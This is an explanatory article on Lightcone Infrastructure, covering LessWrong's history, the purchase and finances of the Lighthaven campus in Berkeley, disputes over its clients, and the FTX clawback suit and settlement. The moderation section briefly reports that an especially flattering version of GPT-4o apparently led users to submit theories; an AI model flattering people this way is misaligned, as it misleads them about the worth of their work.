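# Lightcone Infrastructure and the Lighthaven Campus in Berkeley

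## How the team behind LessWrong came to own a hotel

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a public discussion site on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus on Telegraph Avenue that used to be a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn. Oliver Habryka has led the organisation since he founded its first team in 2017, and he is the source of most of the publicly available numbers on its finances.

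### The website

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and its readers grew into what they call the rationality community. The site then lost its main authors. Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander put most of his writing on his own blog, Slate Star Codex, according to the history of the site on the EA Forum, a discussion board for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers). By 2015 activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak.

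Habryka thought the failing website was holding the whole community back. His team relaunched it in late 2017 with new code and full-time staff. Lightcone Infrastructure said in a November 2024 fundraising appeal that most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak.

The AI Alignment Forum had a narrower aim, which was to get the field's ideas into writing. Habryka writes that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from published texts, because learning its ideas meant talking privately with a few people, chiefly Paul Christiano and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

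Running the sites takes programmers and, increasingly, moderators. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that new content had more than tripled over the year, and that much of it was machine-written text that broke the site's rules. Moderators still have to review these submissions, since some may come from newcomers worth keeping. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka attributes to the release of an especially flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably because its praise led people to think their theories deserved an audience. The team worked on automatic detectors and rebuilt the moderation screen to work like a fast email program, which cut handling time by about 40 percent. It also spent about eight staff-months moving the code to a new framework, partly because AI coding assistants struggled to navigate the old one. Staff disagreed about whether the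 move was worthwhile.

By 2021, besides running the website, the team had written grantmaking software for Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme funded mainly by Tallinn. It also ran retreats and helped organise meetups. The old name had become confusing. Habryka recalled telling a meeting that LessWrong had to decide "what the LessWrong team should set as a top priority for LessWrong", and everyone laughed. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) dates the announcement of the new name to 1 October 2021. In physics, a light cone is the region of space and time that an event can affect, and Habryka liked it as an image of how much a good future might hold.

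In its announcement, Lightcone Infrastructure split its staff into a site team and a campus team, and invited applications from people who wanted to build a campus for 1,000. This was a year before it had a hotel. The two teams never became separate specialties. Lightcone has added about one core employee a year and had seven in late 2024, and Habryka wants each of them to be able to do almost any job in the organisation. He guessed that about 65 percent of their labour in 2025 would go into LessWrong.

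### The Lightcone Offices

Habryka says interviews with LessWrong's users led the team to turn to physical space. More and more users said their work was held back by difficulty finding collaborators and getting good feedback in real conversation. Another website feature would not help much with either problem, and a year of pandemic lockdown had made both worse. Habryka gives no figures for the interviews, so this is his reading of them.

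Lightcone first tried a shared office in Berkeley, which opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. When Lightcone explained the office's closure in 2023, it put the rent at $70,000 a month, food and drink at about $35,000 and contractors at about $5,000. The total was about $1.3 million a year before staff time, and Lightcone recovered little of it from the people who worked there. Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office, counting guests and people who came for parties. Three organisations (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) had their main office there.

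Lightcone first planned to move this office into the Rose Garden Inn. In January 2023 it told members that it would instead close the office for good, and it did so on 24 March. Habryka wrote that the office made sense only if the people it served were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer trusted that they were. Rent had little to do with his decision. He already had doubts before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had paid for much of this community, and the collapse strengthened them. He worried that work like his had helped to speed up the race to build powerful AI. He also regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but awkward.

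His colleague Ben Pace had more practical objections. He thought two sites were too many for a small team to watch closely, and that running an office meant committing to provide the same people with the same desks, which left little room to experiment. He could see few new projects that had come out of chance meetings there, and wanted something closer to a continuous festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached.

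That describes fairly well what Lighthaven became. But Lightcone bought the hotel before it reached these conclusions, partly to house an office it later gave up.

### The purchase

The inn's main house dates from 1903. Successful Meetings' *Rose Garden Inn*, a listing for event planners, describes the inn as an English Tudor mansion with Victorian decor, 40 guest rooms and one meeting room. The property agents Jones Lang LaSalle (JLL) put it on the market in 2021. JLL's *Rose Garden Inn* offered buyers the 40 rooms, just over three-quarters of an acre and permission to build 17 more rooms, in a city where no new hotel had opened since 2000.

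*Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 proposal for a similar campus in Washington, gives a slightly different account, in which the inn was not for sale and Lightcone approached the owners after scrolling through satellite pictures of the East Bay on Google Earth. The accounts could both be true if the owners had taken the inn off the market between the 2021 brochure and Lightcone's approach.

The land's zoning mattered as much as the buildings. The site was zoned for commercial use, the hotel licence came with the sale, and the inn had a record of hosting events, so Lightcone could keep running it as a hotel that also rents out conference space. *Lighthaven DC* estimates that the same plan on a residential plot would have needed a city council vote and at least another year, with a real chance of refusal. Lightcone still needs the city's permission for most improvements and some repairs.

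The hotel cost $16.5 million. According to the complaint FTX's lawyers filed against Lightcone in 2024, the sale closed on or about 4 November 2022, a week before FTX went bankrupt. FTX had sent $1 million for the deposit, but Habryka maintains that no FTX funds went into the purchase, in a statement reprinted in Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*.

Tallinn lent the rest of the money. The loan first appeared publicly in the Alameda County property records, where an entry linked the inn to a Singapore company through an "assignment of rents", a clause that lets a lender collect a property's income if the borrower stops paying. A LessWrong user noticed the entry and asked about the company in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. Nobody replied, but in an EA Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a Lightcone staff member wrote that Lightcone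 owed Tallinn "~$16MM-or-a-hotel at some point in the future".

According to the 2024 complaint, Slimrock belongs to Tallinn and lent $20 million. The loan covered the whole purchase price and left $3.5 million for repairs (staff had earlier said $3.3 million). Slimrock holds a deed of trust over the property, which works much like a mortgage and lets Slimrock take the campus if Lightcone defaults.

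The loan's terms are relatively lenient. *Lighthaven DC* describes an interest-only loan at 5 percent, so Lightcone owes $1 million a year and the debt does not shrink. When Lightcone could not easily make the payment due in November 2024, it negotiated a delay until March 2025. One critic has suggested that the yearly $1 million is an instalment on an interest-free loan, to be paid off over 20 years. The arithmetic would fit, but the payments are more likely interest, because the balance does not seem to be falling. Habryka put the mortgage at $20 million in late 2024, and *Lighthaven DC* gave the same figure in 2026, after Lightcone had made two payments in 2025 alone. Tallinn is both the campus's lender and, through SFF, one of Lightcone's main donors.

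### Who owns it on paper

At the time of the purchase, Lightcone's fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for workshops on reasoning. Because Lightcone had no charitable status of its own, CFAR received money and signed contracts on its behalf. Lightcone's accounts from those years therefore appear under CFAR, whose tax filings for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list both the real estate and the debt.

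A separate company, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, took title to the inn. Property owners often use such a company to keep a building's debts separate from their own. Even so, PacerMonitor's docket for the FTX case, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and the Rose Garden company as separate defendants in May 2024.

Lightcone Infrastructure became independent of CFAR between June 2023 and November 2024. In the June appeal for $3 million to $6 million, Habryka still referred to CFAR as Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, but in the November appeal Lightcone described itself as a registered 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. The campus seems to have moved later, since CFAR's filing for 2024 still included it. *Lighthaven DC* describes the arrangement as of 2026, in which Lighthaven LLC owns and runs the property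 and Lightcone Infrastructure owns the LLC. Habryka once remarked that a Tallinn company held 100 percent of the equity in Lighthaven, which makes sense as a comment on a loan about as large as the property's value but does not match the legal title. Lightcone has also become a fiscal sponsor itself, and in 2025 it took in about $1 million for other people's projects, mostly without charging a fee.

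### The renovation

Staff described the property Lightcone had bought as an "extremely run-down hotel". It had about 20,000 square feet indoors and 10,000 outdoors, the 30,000 total that Lightcone now advertises. The team that had built LessWrong ran the construction itself for about a year. Habryka believes that most skills are general and that a good generalist beats a specialist at most things, and he considers the renovation his best evidence for this. It is only one case, and he is judging his own project, though clients have kept coming back.

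The builders found far more mould and water damage than Habryka had expected, and he later placed the final cost at around the 85th percentile of his own forecasts. He gave the total as about $6 million in the 2024 appeal and as $7 million to $8 million in the discussion underneath it. The larger figure includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring building, which Lightcone owns without a mortgage, and the two totals roughly agree once that is subtracted. Tallinn's loan paid for $3.5 million of the larger total. Most of the rest came from SFF and from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

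In the autumn of 2023 Lightcone announced that the work was finished and opened the campus, by then seven buildings, for bookings.

### Was it extravagant?

Complaints began before the sale had closed. One forum user called the inn a "hotel complex" and cited a rate of $500 a night, which the user found shocking while conceding that almost certainly nobody paid it. Habryka replied that the inn was just a small hotel, with about 40 rooms spread over several buildings. It was in terrible shape, and during the pandemic its rooms had gone for as little as $70, among the cheapest in Berkeley. The $500 figure came from a notice in one of the rooms, which another visitor remembered as dating from the inn's better days. The user corrected the post to say that the purchase was hearsay and not yet complete, and changed "hotel complex" to "hotel".

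That is a fairly good answer to the charge of luxury, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a charity should put $20 million into property at all. When the campus opened, a reader on the EA Forum asked whether it differed morally from Wytham Abbey, the English manor house whose purchase by another effective altruist charity had caused an uproar. Someone replied that Lightcone had at least been open about its plans from early on. On LessWrong, another reader asked why organizers could not simply rent hotels for events. Habryka answered that an owner can alter the rooms and use them in odd ways without asking permission.

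Habryka has also estimated that buying the hotel cost Lightcone about $2.5 million more than keeping its old offices would have. Lightcone spent about $3 million on the renovation beyond what it borrowed, and the campus had lost about $1.5 million on operations by late 2024. Keeping the offices open over the same period would have cost about $2 million. He thinks the purchase looks reasonable in hindsight, but adds that nobody would have been willing to take the risk without FTX, which had encouraged Lightcone to expand.

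The sum depends on the campus being worth the $20 million that Lightcone owes on it. Habryka defends that value by arguing that another owner could also fill the place with weddings and corporate events. But he expects that most buyers would rip out the improvements, turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay about $15 million, which would make the gap $7.5 million.

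## How Lighthaven works, what it earns and what it does for LessWrong

Lightcone put many small seating areas, which it calls nooks, throughout Lighthaven's buildings and gardens. A hotel buyer would probably remove them. A nook suits two to six people and gets uncomfortable beyond about eight. Habryka, who had run large conferences for the effective altruism movement, designed the nooks in response to ordinary venues, where people mostly talk standing in hallways and groups often grow to 20 or more because nothing limits their size. In a nook, the seats run out sooner, so latecomers start another conversation nearby.

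Lightcone Infrastructure said the architect Christopher Alexander heavily influenced the campus. His book *A Pattern Language* catalogues recurring features that make buildings and towns pleasant to use. Habryka recommends skimming it for the parts that appeal, because he thinks anyone who reads it straight through will get bored.

When the campus opened, its buildings had names in alphabetical order, from the Atrium to the Guesthouse, which stands a block away from the rest. The bigger session rooms held about 60 people, and the gardens around one of the houses held more than 200. According to Lightcone, the venue's average rating by late 2024 was 9.4 out of 10 at conferences whose feedback forms asked about it.

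Nooks are less good for activities that need a table. A visitor to METAGAME, a conference at Lighthaven in autumn 2025, found few places to play a casual board game because there were so few tables. The visitor wrote this in a comment on *Lighthaven East*, a feasibility study for the proposed Washington campus, and added that two small groups trying to negotiate would also want a table between them.

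Small rooms can also keep people apart. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), a satirical piece for the Oakland Review of Books, describes an evening at the campus for people afraid that AI would kill them. The moderator asked sceptics of the danger to raise their hands, and a panellist then led them to a couch in a wood-panelled room. Thornton took this as a way to get doubters out of the story, but it might equally have given them a better hearing than a question from the floor.

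Habryka wants people to stay at Lighthaven for a weekend, several weeks, several months or years, with each longer-staying group drawn from the one before. He compares the newcomers to a river and the people who settle to the sediment that builds up its shore. In late 2024 the settled group consisted of six people with long-term support on campus, including the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Habryka also hoped to house a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed that year, but meant to build it up slowly.

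### Who runs the events

Outside organisations run nearly everything at Lighthaven. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. In 2025, the busiest year up to then, Lightcone organised only two of the events itself.

LessOnline, an annual gathering for bloggers, began in 2024 and only just broke even that year. More than 600 people came to the second, including Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and it made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 with about half as much work from Lightcone's core staff. The 360 people who returned the feedback form rated the event 8.5 on average and the venue 9.1. LessOnline was scheduled again in 2026, when *Lighthaven East* invited readers to a workshop there about the Washington plan.

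The other was Inkhaven, a residency in November 2025 at which 41 writers each had to publish a blog post every day for a month. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, though about half needed financial help, and sponsors added about $75,000. Habryka estimates that Inkhaven still cost Lightcone around $50,000 on balance, mainly because Lightcone couldn't rent the campus to other clients for most of the month.

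The best-known outside event is Manifest, a conference that Manifold brought to Lighthaven in 2023 and 2024. Manifold is a prediction-market company, which lets people bet on future events and uses the prices as forecasts. The biggest client in 2025 was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which booked the campus for five months. The evening Thornton attended in September 2026 was also an outside event. Its hosts ran a website called Extinction is Optional, and posters around the campus advertised a march to the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand a pause in AI development. The moderator said there were 500 people in the audience, but Thornton counted about 70.

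### What a booking costs

When the campus opened, Lightcone quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, with large discounts for projects it thought good for the world. In 2024 it began using a formula for organisations it already knew. The organiser first states the highest price at which it would still choose Lighthaven over its next-best venue. Lightcone then estimates its marginal cost, the extra money it would spend to host the event. The price is halfway between the two.

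If an event costs Lightcone $10,000 and is worth $20,000 to its organiser, the price is $15,000. Lightcone gets $5,000 towards fixed costs such as the interest on its loan, and the organiser gets $5,000 of value that it does not pay for. The event is worth 1.33 times what Lightcone charges for it.

These proportions also hold on average, since organisers valued their events at about twice Lightcone's marginal cost overall. Habryka therefore multiplies all of the campus's event revenue by 1.33. Revenue of $3.1 million in 2025 gives about $4.1 million of value, against costs of $3.6 million. He concludes that anyone who already thinks the organisations that meet there deserve donations should think the campus does too.

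Organisers report their own valuations, but the formula gives them a reason to understate rather than inflate them, because each extra dollar of stated value adds 50 cents to the price. Habryka also says that many organisers raised their estimates after the event. With revenue held fixed, the campus would still be worth its costs in 2025 if organisers valued their events at only about 1.4 times the marginal cost, rather than twice.

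It is less clear that the ratio holds for all of Lightcone's clients. Lightcone found it among organisations it had worked with before and then applied it to the rest. A company that pays the market rate may value the venue at little more than the price, which would lower the ratio. Events that Lightcone hosts for free would raise it, because they produce value but no revenue.

The bigger problem is that an organiser's willingness to pay doesn't show that its event benefits anyone else. Many organisers are charities that spend donated money. If one would pay $20,000 for a weekend at Lighthaven, that shows only how it would divide a grant between a venue and its other expenses. Some donors support both Lightcone and its clients, so the estimate partly counts those donors' earlier judgements as evidence. Habryka acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the reader approving of the clients,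 and a reader who doubts them learns little from the calculation. The annual costs also leave out the donated money spent on the renovation.

One commenter concluded instead from the formula that Lightcone Infrastructure could reasonably charge regular clients almost the most they would pay, because they would lose their whole share of the gain if Lightcone went bankrupt and sold the campus. Lightcone reprinted the comment in its appeal for 2026. In the example above, the price would rise from $15,000 to nearly $20,000. If every client had paid its full valuation and had kept coming, the campus would have covered all its costs in 2025. *Lighthaven East* defends the low prices by arguing that they earn goodwill, which brings in donations when Lightcone appeals to the public.

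### The accounts

Lightcone has published a result for 2024, a forecast for 2025 and a result for 2025. In millions of dollars they are:

| | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Upkeep, improvements, staff and taxes | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Left to pay interest | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Interest for the year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

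The table lists each year's interest under the year it belongs to, although Lightcone paid the 2024 instalment late. In both years the campus earned enough to cover its running costs and part of the interest, and donations covered the rest.

Habryka originally projected $1 million of revenue and $800,000 of upkeep for 2024. Both came out $800,000 higher, so the loss was exactly what he had projected. In 2025, revenue was $600,000 above forecast and running costs were $1 million above. Some of that spending paid for improvements that should last, so the shortfall is not purely an operating cost.

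About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption. Approval usually takes two to three years and would bring a refund of the tax paid in the meantime. With the refund, the campus would have almost broken even in 2025.

*Lighthaven East* gives a higher operating profit for that year, roughly $850,000 on revenue of $3.25 million, than the $600,000 or so implied by Lightcone's own numbers. The study may have left out the property tax, which would account for most of the difference. Lightcone's fundraising page, on the other hand, mentions about $500,000 of donations for the campus, apparently in the same year, instead of $400,000. All of these numbers come from Lightcone or people close to it, but by all of them the campus earned most, but not all, of its interest payment in 2025.

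Only projections are available for 2026. MATS brought in about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the campus's revenue, and then decided to move to its own building. Habryka nonetheless expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. MATS had paid less per day than almost any other client, so he thought its departure would help in the long run, though probably not fully within the year. *Lighthaven East*, from around the middle of 2026, reports a projection of $3.5 million, enough to pay the interest in full, but also sparse bookings for the autumn.

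Lighthaven has limited room to raise revenue through more bookings. A staff member once counted 11 unbooked weekends in one year, some of them around Christmas, when big events are hard to attract. Most further revenue growth would have to come from higher prices or richer clients.

### Does the campus improve LessWrong?

In 2024, Habryka proposed better writing on LessWrong as a test of Lighthaven. He wrote that people usually meet the community's ideas online, but those who become serious contributors to the site mostly do so after three or four years of meeting and talking to others in person. If Lighthaven had no good effect on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, he added, something would have gone quite wrong. He thought it was too early to tell and expected to wait another two to three years, until somewhere between late 2026 and late 2027.

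The best figures so far come from Inkhaven, whose participants wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong in November 2025. Their posts averaged 50 karma, the site's vote score, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. They also wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. Lightcone concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another post to reach the top 20. But by its own counts, 5.2 percent of Inkhaven posts and 1.7 percent of the others reached the top 20, which makes an Inkhaven post about three times as likely.

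The gap is large, but it is hard to know how much of it the campus caused. Lightcone described the residents as great writers, and people willing to pay thousands of dollars to blog for a month are unusual. They may also have put mainly their better posts on LessWrong, since 41 people publishing every day for 30 days would produce about 1,230 posts, roughly six times the number that appeared on the site. Residents who spent the month together may also have read and voted for each other's work more than strangers would.

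A better test would compare the same writers before, during and after their stay, or compare them with people who took on a similar challenge at home, as some LessWrong users did that autumn under the name Halfhaven. Even then, a good result might come mostly from the daily deadline rather than the nooks.

The effect on quantity is more convincing. Many of those 212 posts would probably not exist without the residency, and its net cost of $50,000 comes to about $240 per post. Lightcone quotes one reader who thought the site had become livelier and covered a wider range of topics. The reader said the interesting discussions had moved back into full posts from the short notes they had been in during September.

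Beyond Inkhaven, there is little evidence of the campus's effects. Habryka guesses that 1 percent of the 1,000 most important conversations in the Bay Area over the year, or ten conversations, took place during events at Lighthaven, but he does not describe a way to identify them. LessWrong's traffic rose sharply in 2025, but Habryka thinks that visits by AI agents roughly doubled the measured increase, and there is no evidence connecting the rest to the campus.

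### Who may use it

When Lighthaven opened for bookings in 2023, a Lightcone employee wrote that they were mostly happy to do business with anyone, whatever their worldview, and that ideology would matter mainly in deciding which events to subsidize. Two disputes have since tested that policy.

In June 2024 the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about Lightcone, its FTX money and the speakers at Manifest. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) is a rebuttal by someone who attended. According to its hostile summary, the article accused Lightcone of buying the campus with FTX's money to hold conferences that gave a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists. The attendee called the reporting shabby and described a mathematics lecture, a debate about AI safety and a night market where people traded rare items. Habryka disputed the claims about FTX's money.

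The article did contain errors, and the Guardian corrected one of them. A critic on the EA Forum thought the errors had made it too easy to defend Manifest. In *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, a thread named after the article's headline, the critic complained that almost everyone was discussing the mistakes and hardly anyone was discussing the unchallenged claim that speakers and attendees had ties to racist and eugenicist groups. The critic wanted one of them, the political writer Richard Hanania, kept away from any event with effective altruist funding. The complaint about the discussion seems right, whatever one thinks of Hanania. A conference can have a good mathematics lecture and still have a badly chosen guest list, and Lightcone's accounts aren't evidence about either.

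The second dispute was about an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) objected that many people had donated to keep Lighthaven open because they thought it helped humanity survive AI. Samin had donated himself and somewhat regretted it. He reported that Habryka, when asked, was also willing to rent the campus to AI companies to recruit researchers who would make their systems more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin thought this made Lighthaven a commercial venue like any other, and he would not donate to a Marriott. Habryka's willingness also seems inconsistent with his reasons for closing the Lightcone Offices, which included the fear that work like his had sped up the AI race.

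Habryka replied that this was technically true but that everything depended on the price. He had in mind charging three to four times Lightcone's usual cost, or possibly more. The event that costs $10,000 to host would then bring in $30,000 to $40,000, where a friendly charity might pay $15,000. At a high enough price, he argued, the company would lose more than it gained. Another commenter pointed out that a company would accept the price only if it believed it was coming out ahead. Habryka's case really only requires Lightcone to do more good with the fee than the event does harm, even if the company gains too. Donors who think that helping an AI company is simply wrong will not accept that trade at any price. One reader also recalled that an earlier comment by Habryka had not given the impression that the charge would be very high.

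Samin published his complaint at the start of his Inkhaven residency. By his account, Lightcone later banned him from Lighthaven and put him on a list that it shares with event organisers, alongside people under restraining orders. He found it strange that the ban covered events other people ran, while "Beff Jezos" could still come. Jezos is an online campaigner for faster AI development who, in Samin's view, misrepresents the community in bad faith. If Samin is right about the list, Lightcone has some say over who attends a conference like Manifest. It seems to use that power against people it expects to cause trouble in person, and to let organisers decide whether to exclude people for their opinions.

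## The FTX grants, the lawsuit and the settlement

The Guardian based its account of Lightcone's FTX money on a court filing. On 13 May 2024, about a month before the article appeared, five FTX companies had sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor, CFAR, for almost $5 million. The companies had been bankrupt since November 2022, and their new managers were collecting money to repay creditors, including FTX's customers. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and a few colleagues had misused customers' deposits, some of which had gone to charities through FTX's foundation.

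### What FTX paid

FTX's lawyers listed transfers on six dates in 2022. Protos reports a $2 million grant in March, followed by 14 transfers worth $2.9 million up to October. The complaint gives the purpose of 12 of those 14, and the other two total about $400,000.

| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | Grant |
| 8 July and 20 September | About $400,000 together | Other transfers |
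| 13 July | $500,000 | Deposit on the inn |
| 18 August | $500,000 | Deposit on the inn |
| 3 October | $1.5 million, in ten parts | General support for Lightcone |

The transfers add up to $4.9 million only if they include the $1 million deposit, which Protos counts as additional. Without the deposit, FTX gave about $3.9 million, which is consistent with the roughly $4 million in grants that Habryka reported on the EA Forum in mid-2024.

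According to Habryka, the grants went mostly to the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven. FTX's lawyers alleged that a material portion had helped to buy and renovate the inn. They alleged this "upon information and belief", meaning that they suspected it but had not yet been able to prove it. Both sides had a legal reason to prefer their own version, since it is much easier to recover money from a hotel than from office rent that has already been paid.

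Habryka's version is fairly convincing for the purchase, because Tallinn's loan covered the whole price and Lightcone did not need FTX's money to complete it. The renovation is less clear, because the October grant arrived 39 days before FTX went bankrupt and Lightcone could use it for almost any charitable purpose. Habryka maintains that by the bankruptcy, Lightcone had less than $700,000 of grant money that it had not spent or legally committed. If it used up the older grants first, it must have spent or committed at least $800,000 of the October grant in those 39 days.

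That was possible, since Lightcone was spending $8 million a year around that time. But excluding construction, it spent an average of only about $2.3 million a year, or roughly $250,000 in 39 days. Long commitments such as an office lease might explain the gap. Otherwise, some of the money probably went into the hotel, either directly or by covering other bills and freeing up funds for it.

FTX wired the deposit to the title company handling the sale, which held it in escrow as a neutral party. FTX's lawyers described the deposit as a loan due once Lightcone had its financing, and they found no record of repayment. Habryka replied that Lightcone never had the money. By his account, it was due back at FTX around the time the sale closed. A week later, on 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy, his contacts there disappeared, and the title company could not reach North Dimension, the FTX company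 that had sent the payments. After a few weeks, the title company asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had.

In mid-2024 Habryka believed the $1 million was still with the title company and could not explain why the estate had not collected it. A commenter pointed out that escrow in California usually takes four to eight weeks. Both accounts of the deposit could be true, because FTX could be missing $1 million that Lightcone never received. Habryka says Lightcone tried to put the estate and the title company in touch, but it also left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023.

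### Why a charity can owe back a gift

Lawyers call this kind of claim a clawback. It rests on section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations*. A trustee, or a bankrupt company acting in that role, can cancel a transfer the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy if the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, which is called actual fraud. The trustee can also cancel a transfer for constructive fraud, which requires no bad intent, if, for example, the company was insolvent and got too little in return.

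The estate could seek to recover payments made as far back as November 2020, two years before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Every payment to Lightcone fell in the last nine months of that period. The estate can also use state law, which can reach back further, according to *Enhancing the Estate*, a text on bankruptcy law, but the extra time made no difference in Lightcone's case.

Once the court cancels a transfer, section 550 lets the estate recover the property or its value from whoever first received it, as the legal education group SBLI explains. Lightcone could therefore owe the money even if it had spent all of it on the work FTX wanted to support. The law protects people who dealt with a bankrupt company in good faith, but only to the extent that they gave it something of value. A caterer who served lunch at FTX can usually keep the payment, but good faith alone doesn't protect a charity,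 which normally gives its donor nothing comparable in return.

The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 created an exception. Reicher's *Drafting Glitches* quotes the rule, which protects a donation of up to 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income, or more if the gift fits the donor's usual pattern of giving. Lightcone could not use this exception, for two reasons. The donor has to be a "natural person", under the definition in Justia's *2010 US Code*, and FTX was a group of companies with a foundation attached. The exception also applies only to constructive fraud, so it does not protect a gift if the donor meant to cheat creditors.

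Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" here. He says several judges have reluctantly ruled against charities and asked for the law to change. He suggested extending the 1998 exception to cover gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter who knew the statute well replied that this would not have protected Lightcone, because the exception would still not cover actual fraud.

The commenter did not think other reforms would help much either. FTX made all its payments to Lightcone within about seven months, so a shorter reach-back period would have to be very short to help, and that would let the owners of a failing company give its money away just before the creditors arrived. A limit based on profits would not have protected any of the grants, because FTX reported huge losses to the tax authorities. A limit based on income would have to suit both technology companies and grocery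 chains, which take in a lot of money but keep little of it. For large gifts, the commenter was inclined to consider strong protection only where the donor had passed a proper audit. The commenter seems right about Lightcone, though Habryka's change could still help a charity whose corporate donor failed without fraud.

### A test case with another charity

A later ruling gives some idea of how Lightcone might have fared in court. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on artificial intelligence, received $685,000 from FTX's foundation in 2022 and asked the court to dismiss the estate's claim. Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware mostly refused in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 27 February 2026.

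Goodly argued that the money came from the foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Owens thought the estate had alleged enough to treat the foundation and the companies as one operation. The same insiders controlled both, and on the day of each donation the money had passed from the companies through the foundation to Goodly.

Goodly also argued that the donations had no real connection to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that charity gave Bankman-Fried a good reputation, which helped to hide the fraud and attract investors and business partners, and that he was counting on growth to replace the missing deposits. The estate had failed to show such a connection in an FTX case from October 2024, in which the same court found no explanation of how buying a company had furthered the fraud.

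Owens dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. But she let the fraudulent-transfer claims for the same $685,000 proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so Goodly could still win. Even so, the ruling weakens the idea that Lightcone had an easy defence, because its October grant had also come from an account held by the foundation.

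### The letters, the offer and the lawsuit

FTX's estate tried to contact CFAR several times in 2023. According to court filings described by Protos, CFAR ignored it for months and replied only after the estate filed a motion in October to obtain information through the court.

Habryka confirmed that Lightcone had left some of the messages unanswered. Everyone he asked had told him to find a lawyer before talking to FTX, and he spent several months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers because so much was at stake. He remembers asking each of them about the letters and being told to wait, because nobody knew whether the estate was ready to settle such claims and it would use anything he said against him. He now thinks the advice was probably a mistake. He also thinks that "my lawyer told me so" is a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he does not feel very guilty about a decision he made with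 no experience of such disputes.

Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka says the estate refused, made no counter-offer and then sued.

The commenter who had discussed the 1998 law calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. They also asked whether CFAR and the company holding the hotel had offered anything, and whether the estate would have had to drop its claims against them as well. If the estate had to drop those claims, Lightcone's own lack of cash was not a good reason to think the offer fair. Habryka declined to answer because he might lose the confidentiality of his lawyers' advice by discussing legal strategy in public. The question was a good one because the $900,000 apparently left out real estate, including the mortgage-free building next to the hotel.

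PacerMonitor lists the lawsuit as case 24-50066 in the Delaware bankruptcy court, before Judge John Dorsey. The plaintiffs, who included North Dimension and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, sued the FTX Foundation, CFAR and the two Lightcone companies. One of these, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., had almost no assets. Habryka had set it up to house future projects, and its most substantial activity by mid-2024 was receiving $50 from him in its bank account. The grants had gone to the Lightcone that operated inside CFAR.

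In June the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to respond. On 16 July, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024) reported that a Berkeley nonprofit had asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case against it. The city and the amount match those in this lawsuit.

The parties settled for $1.7 million sometime between that request and late November 2024, when Habryka described the terms in his appeal for donations. The settlement was $1 million more than Lightcone had first offered and about 44 percent of the grants, which Habryka rounds to half. Legal fees added about $600,000, or roughly 15 percent of the grants, bringing the total to around $2.3 million. Lightcone might have had to pay $3.9 million if it had lost over the grants alone. However, the fees were nearly as much as its original offer, and none of that money went to FTX's customers. Habryka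 also spent most of his energy that year on the case.

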